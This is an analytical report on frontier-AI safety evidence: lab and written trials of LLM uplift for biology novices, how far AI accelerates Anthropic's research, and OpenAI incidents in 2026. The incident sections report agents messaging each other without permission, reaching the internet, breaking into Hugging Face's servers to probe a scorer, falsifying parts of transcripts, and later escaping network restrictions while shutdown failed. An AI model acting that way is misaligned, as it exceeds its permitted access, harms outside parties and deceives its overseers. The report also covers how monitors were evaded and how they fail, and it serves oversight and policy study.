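The research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

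The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62.

This result is compatible with the models being useless and with them more than doubling the success rate. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. So few people in either group finished that, by the researchers' later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

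The secondary outcomes mostly favoured the models. People with models succeeded more often at four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This comparison is weaker, though, because people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random selection.

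The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group did better at 21 of them. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit from the models and make a very large one unlikely.

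The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that major AI developers belong to, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders gave advice but had no authority over the design. The team also registered the main outcome in advance, which would have made it hard to switch to a more convenient one later.

### Why written trials show larger effects

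A study of written and computer-based tasks the same month found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite safeguards.

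The written study's design is weaker than its narrow range suggests, because only ten people answered the questions, alternating between working with and without models. Each person answered many questions, which makes the estimate more precise for those ten but doesn't make them representative of anyone else. Another 47 people did the programming tasks.

Both studies used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the age of the models doesn't explain the different results. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because a fourfold gain is possible only if the control group succeeds at most a quarter of the time. In the laboratory, 55.3% of the control group managed to grow cells, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded.

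Laboratory work also needs tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. A written trial doesn't test this skill, so graders may give full marks for an instruction that the writer couldn't carry out.

The models' own mistakes mattered too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the Active Site transcripts and notebooks for a task that began with a decision at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 finished the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect materials and used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used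 a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on work could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), although those 29 people may also have been better in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to show larger effects. This is plausible, but better advice may not lead to better laboratory work, and only another trial with people could show how much the newer models' advice helps.

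Biosecurity researchers disagree about what these results mean for the threshold. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on an attacker's inexperience is risky. Active Site's data partly support them. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model, a task the researchers had expected beginners to find hard. Jia and Mak work at SecureBio, whose staff also took part in the written study and the reanalysis, so much of the argument on this side comes from one organisation.

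Hong and colleagues conclude that written tests may overestimate how much models help in practice, and that developers should check their own conclusions in a physical laboratory. On this view, writing an excellent protocol doesn't show that a model can turn a novice into a threat. But they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since a determined attacker might use the models more skilfully than their participants did.

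The two positions differ less than they seem to, because they address different questions. If a developer must apply safeguards unless it can rule out that its model has reached the threshold, it must still do so after the laboratory study, since the models might have more than doubled the success rate. But no published trial has come close to showing that models have already given novices the ability to make a biological weapon, so that claim lacks support.

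### Novices and experts

A model may help a trained biologist more than a beginner, because the biologist asks better questions and notices bad answers. The research review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices for this reason. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

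In the written study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

A trial with novices can underestimate how much a model helps the people most likely to succeed. Experts who judge a model can make the opposite mistake and overestimate its help. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview told Anthropic that it helped most where the user knew least, but one of them cautioned that this might be because people can't recognise errors outside their own field.

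### Results that arrive late

Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February. By then Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6, which none of the participants had used. A trial's age matters more when it finds little effect, because a more capable successor could help novices much more than the model tested. If the older model already helped them a great deal, its successor probably would too.

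Eight weeks is also a long time for a developer who may need to decide within days whether to continue a training run. Company trials are small partly because they have to be quick, and even a quick trial may have to use an unfinished model. Anthropic ran its trials of Mythos Preview on an earlier version and relied on automated tests to argue that the released model had similar abilities.

A reliable way to predict laboratory results from automated scores would reduce the delay. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who spent many years in biodefence, examined in a preprint how far existing measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduced the preprint in September. In October, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (UVA School of Data Science, 2026) announced funding for Turner and colleagues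 to study how closely automated scores track real laboratory ability. If the scores track it closely, developers could judge a threshold with a test that takes hours instead of months of laboratory work.

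## Company data on how far AI speeds up AI research

Nobody outside Anthropic can run an experiment to check whether Claude is speeding up the company's research, whereas anyone with enough money can recruit novices and test whether a model helps them grow cells. The evidence consists of Anthropic's own records, such as the scores of unreleased models, staff surveys, the amount of code engineers produce, computing budgets and headcount. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic went from ruling out that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research to announcing that it had. The definition of the threshold changed in between, and METR, which saw some of the private records, twice objected to how Anthropic had supported or worded its conclusions.

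### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model reached the first AI research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A higher threshold covered dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress in one year, relative to the average pace from 2018 to early 2024.

The version in force since July 2026 sets the threshold by the pace of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

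A model can meet this threshold without being able to do any one researcher's whole job, if it speeds up the staff enough. A forecast can also be enough, since Anthropic only has to expect the doubling.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a company reaches the threshold. Suppose the fictional Larkfield's models gained 8 points on some index in one year and 12 in the next, before AI did much of the work, and now gain 20 a year. Progress has doubled compared with the average of the two earlier years, but it has risen by only two thirds compared with the faster year, which leaves Larkfield below the threshold.

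### Sixteen employees in February

By February 2026, Claude models had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant believed it met the threshold.

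METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. One serious problem was that the most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR asked for an option such as "less than 1%", or a blank for writing in any percentage.

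Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, this check could make the result more reassuring but not less. METR saw summaries of the conversations, found no reason to suspect strong pressure, and rated the issue as minor.

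One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant fault in how Anthropic presented the evidence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text, so it dropped the objection when it updated the review.

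METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the table with the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated the wording and the small sample as minor issues. It was more worried about whether employees can judge such things at all. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. This shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, although that mistake would lead staff to overrate a model, so it doesn't suggest that Anthropic missed a danger.

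Even a larger survey with better wording would have addressed too narrow a question. As METR pointed out, AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while humans only chose the research direction. Progress might then speed up enormously without full automation. The July threshold is better in this respect because it would count that situation.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. But METR had also run its own tests, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic didn't have the evidence from public use when it released Opus 4.6 in February, and a developer would never have such evidence for a model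 it used only internally.

### The public and private versions in August

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on it, noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, and that its best task-based tests had saturated. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. In the public text, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

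Anthropic was less sure in the private version it gave METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator corresponded to a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

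METR was right about this. The public sentence was accurate for that indicator, since 1.97 is below 2, but no method of measuring research speed can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A reader of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic had checked and was below the threshold, while a reader of the private version would have learned that the company was near the threshold and might be over it. Anthropic could have published its doubt without revealing research secrets, because the doubt was about a number it had already published in its policy.

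METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its "early warning threshold" by then. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low, but a warning is much less useful if the public learns of it nearly four months later.

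### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a separate study with its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The team relied on documents and conversations, and according to Brinsa, it had no access to the unreleased models and never asked to try them.

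Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can plot models from different years on the same scale even after older tests have saturated. To estimate acceleration, researchers fit one line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be a factor of 1.9.

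METR's main analysis put the acceleration at 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces how the figure grew. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 or more, and a later document on a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. The internal models also made it much less plausible that Claude Mythos had been a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, which a critic could still have argued from released models alone. This is a good argument for giving outsiders this kind of data.

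METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the later rise was only the scores catching up with the models' ability, and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' scores are misleading.

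The estimate also covers only tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with a broader claim than METR's, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Later that month, METR tried models on research work that requires more judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on the index could therefore double while progress in choosing what to research rises much less.

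### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic might have sped up because it bought more chips or hired more people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

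The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. Brinsa recounts two of the interviews. One researcher said coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, but with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Benchmark scores can't settle the dispute, because a new training method can raise them just as AI assistance can. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four public measures of capability, at about the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. In the same few months, developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power to run each model. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggested that developers had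 not focused their training on that kind of setting. A similar change in training could have contributed to Anthropic's results in late 2025, when METR thought factors other than AI mattered most.

METR's other evidence included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Outsiders can't weigh most of it, because Anthropic redacted what METR described in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

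That reason is credible, because a chart showing which part of training had improved fastest would help a competitor decide where to look. Despite the redactions, readers can still examine the benchmark estimate, including its range and assumptions, but they must largely take METR's word that AI caused most of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, according to Brinsa, and said of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

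### Whether 1.9 crosses a threshold of 2

METR's main estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval includes the threshold of 2, so the benchmark data do not show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumptions about how task difficulty varies. When METR varied its analysis, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

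| Estimate | Times the earlier rate | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 | None reported |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | None reported |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The choice of baseline also affects the estimate. METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had an earlier stretch 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Brinsa notes that Anthropic was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. But if AI was already helping a little in 2025, the pace without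 AI was lower than the baseline, and the true acceleration is higher than 1.9.

The second condition is also open to interpretation. If progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. This falls short if the condition is read strictly, as requiring AI alone to double the pace. But in Cotra's summary, the doubling only has to be plausibly attributable to AI, so Anthropic doesn't have to subtract the other causes.

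Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. That is a reasonable reading of METR's overall judgement, which drew on more than the benchmarks. The published numbers alone support a weaker claim, that Anthropic was close to the threshold and could not rule out having crossed it. Because the threshold is meant as an early warning, this should be enough to trigger the response, as it was when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold.

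### Anthropic's announcement in November

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reported. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. A company files an S-1 with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. It can be sued for misleading investors in an S-1, so it has a strong reason to disclose a risk there that it might play down elsewhere.

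Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Acting on a forecast is also more cautious, since the company doesn't have to wait for the acceleration to show up in several models' scores.

But a forecast about unreleased models is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The wording also let Anthropic say it had reached the threshold without conceding that it had done so by July, so its disagreement with METR over the August report remains unresolved. The announcement matters in practice because the clauses that could oblige Anthropic to delay development, depending on what its competitors do, apply only to a company at or near this threshold.

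### Why faster coding need not mean equally fast progress

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Code is only one part of research, so research as a whole may have sped up by less. Suppose a researcher spends half the week programming and the other half reading, planning and discussing results. If AI makes the programming eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56 of a week, and the researcher gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even if the programming took no time, the researcher would get only twice as much done.

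Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that colleagues disagree with, drew a stronger conclusion from the same figure. If each new line of code is as useful as an old one, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa infers this from what people chose to do. In the Larkfield example, if the other half of the job were a strict bottleneck, the researcher would have no use for more than twice as much code. Merging eight times as much suggests that extra code can partly replace other kinds of work, for example when people try out an idea instead of debating it.

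Using the eightfold increase in code to estimate faster research depends heavily on the assumption that the code is equally useful. A commenter on Kwa's essay described the experience of a team that can test many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. AI may also write longer code for the same task, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. So although the increase is good evidence that AI has changed how Anthropic's staff work, it doesn't reliably measure how much faster the company's models improve.

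Staff surveys produce large figures too. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. When Anthropic published an earlier survey figure of four times for Mythos, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* exactly what the question was and how long people had spent answering it. In its own survey on AI use, METR (2026) called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, because they are cheap but people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities.

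Controlled trials have also become less reliable. In a February update on its trials with programmers, METR (2026) reported that the study was systematically missing the tasks on which people expected AI to help most, so its estimate was probably too low. The study was also likely missing the most active AI users. The surveys may therefore overstate the gain from AI while the trials understate it.

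A twelvefold gain for each employee could still fit with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra explains why with a simple model, which starts from the two sources of improvement, more training compute and better algorithms. Write the growth from each as *c* and *a*. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor *k*:

c + k × a = 2 × (c + a), so k = 2 + c/a

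*k* is 3 if the two sources contribute equally and 2.5 if algorithms contribute twice as much as compute. Researchers therefore have to find better algorithms about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't supply more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. To triple that rate with the same computing power, labour has to become nine times as productive. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for *k*, which implies that labour becomes 4 to 9 times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes more help every month. Cotra roughly estimates that labour would need to be 10 times as productive today.

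The same model can be run forwards to convert the employees' figure of 12 into a speed-up in discovery. If it leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, the speed-up is √12, or about 3.5. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, overall progress would then be about 2.2 times as fast. Cotra finds it surprising that this is so close to METR's estimate, but the match is weak evidence because the result depends on assumptions that nobody has measured well. For example, if labour accounted for 30% of discovery and experiments for 70%, the same twelvefold gain would make overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

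The model is more useful for showing why a doubling in the rate of progress would be a big change. In the version with equal weights, a company whose staff become twice as productive progresses only 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would have to be doing a great deal of the work for progress to double.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's figures

OpenAI measures how much research its models can do unaided. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

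The success rate doubled in seven months, which would make research about 40% faster if these tasks were typical of all a researcher's work and handing them over took no time. The researcher would have had 77% of the work left in March and 54% in October, and so would have worked 1.3 times as fast as without agents in March and 1.9 times as fast in October. With equal weights, Cotra's model converts the 1.9 into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The real figure could be higher because agents also help with tasks they can't finish, or lower because researchers probably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage, and someone has to check the results.

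By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. According to the model's documentation, it has reached neither of Google DeepMind's critical levels for AI research, automation and acceleration. FutureSearch (2026) estimated a roughly 31% chance that a crossing of the company's lower alert thresholds would be reported by the end of 2027.

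Google DeepMind may get less research help from its models than Anthropic does. But the two companies use different indices and baselines, and Google DeepMind attributed an above-trend result to compute and organisation while METR was attributing most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. METR had access to Anthropic's records for eleven weeks, whereas Google DeepMind was reporting on itself. AI wrote most of the code at both companies, but only one reported a clear acceleration, which weakens any inference from AI's share of the code to faster research.

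Google DeepMind's account may also be changing. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports on an interview published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index with a steady trend, but the October index could not include models that the company finished afterwards.

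## Incidents and pauses during training

Between the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the end of September, OpenAI halted parts of its training twice, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached outside systems during tests. Outsiders can use these events to judge what the frameworks required, which safeguards were in place and which failed.

### The July incident

The problem began in May and June, when OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in these runs (running copies of a model that work through tasks with tools) found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither in many of the environments. An internal team noticed examples of both in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an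 outage in a shared service, and the security team rebuilt it. But the leaders of that response did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.

By 8 July, agents attempting the ExploitGym hacking test were in contact again. Most of the activity came from one internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had its own security alert on 19 July and worked out the next day that its models were responsible.

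The test encouraged this behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer they needed because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, and none of this raised their scores.

### What the framework required in July

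OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to have required no particular containment or monitoring for this evaluation, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. OpenAI may therefore have complied fully with the framework even though its models attacked another company.

OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments, and it already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. But it did not run those monitors on these evaluations. Constantin reported that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

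This explanation suggests that the if-then rule has a gap. If safeguards depend on a test of how dangerous a model is, the developer has to guess which safeguards the test itself needs. OpenAI had a good reason to remove some protections, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which doesn't affect the model's score.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. A monitor tuned on one incident should do well on that incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the system would handle a different one.

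OpenAI's records also contained earlier warnings. Staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common as the run went on, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. After the incident, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

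### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside researchers while its own investigation was under way. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free AI model use. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps.

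The team received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts showing the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the exchange and about 700 in the attack. The agents divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments. Many joined the attack after writing in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

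METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary cause of the incident was agents looking up solutions online. METR concluded that the agents did it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so a developer can't assume that a transcript is accurate just because its own software produced it. That matters well beyond this incident because monitors and investigators both depend on such records.

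METR's investigation covered little of what a reader would need to judge OpenAI's framework. It excluded the earlier events in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's handling of the incident and its planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. METR had too much material to read, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". The data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity.

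OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR said that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in places marked in the text. METR also acknowledged that its team knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. The report is strong evidence about what the agents did in one week of July, but it provides no evidence about why OpenAI missed the warnings or whether the new safeguards work.

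### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each piece of affected work to decide what could safely resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced on 18 August was in addition to these measures. The largest planned run remained on hold while staff trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that the safeguards worked.

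The possibility that Astra had Critical hacking ability gave OpenAI a second reason to stop. Pausing the Astra work that fell short of the new security standards came close to applying the framework directly, though the framework did not require a pause for models below Critical. Outsiders can't tell whether the incident or the Astra evidence alone would have been enough to cause the pause. They also can't measure the pause well, since OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two weeks began, according to Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper.

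The most lasting change was the August monitoring rule. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal deployment, which it considered the riskiest work. The rule extended monitoring to evaluations like the one in July for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools.

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, much faster than the 11 days it took in July. Even a 30-minute delay would have given the agents some time, since METR found that more than 50 of them had joined the main exchange within a few hours of the first message.

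Monitoring requires extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. Suppose Larkfield uses 1,000 chips to run models on monitored tasks. It would need about 200 more for the monitors. If those 1,000 chips were 40% of the company's total, the monitors would use the equivalent of 8% of its computing power. That is a large share, but a developer could sustain it permanently, whereas during a pause it loses the use of an entire training run.

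The rule still shares a weakness with the old arrangement: it depends on staff to judge whether a model has reached Sol's level of ability. The model behind the July incident would clearly have qualified, but OpenAI had already misjudged that model once. The monitors also rely partly on written reasoning, and research, including work at Anthropic, has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki said OpenAI knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

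### The September pause

On 20 September, an incident tested the new arrangements. An internal research model was learning to answer questions by searching a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have access to the live internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot.

OpenAI's written safety argument for this run, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could reach the internet, but monitoring worked as assumed, raising an alert within 15 minutes, which a person acknowledged three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model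 escaped containment* (2026).

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Cybersecurity evaluation | Reinforcement learning run |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | Not running | Running |
| From first internet access to an alert | 11 days | Within 15 minutes |
| From the alert to a stop | OpenAI began stopping runs the same day | About two and a half hours |
| Outside systems reached | Hugging Face and others | A public chatbot |

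Detection had improved greatly in two months, but the process for stopping the model had improved less. The August rules allow staff 30 minutes before a pause when an alert is of the most serious kind. If this alert was of that kind, the response took about two hours too long. The delay did little harm because the model was only consulting a chatbot, but agents with the same aims as those in July could have used the time to attack someone.

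OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It announced this on 25 September. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that this came hours after OpenAI said it was reviewing summer incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape.

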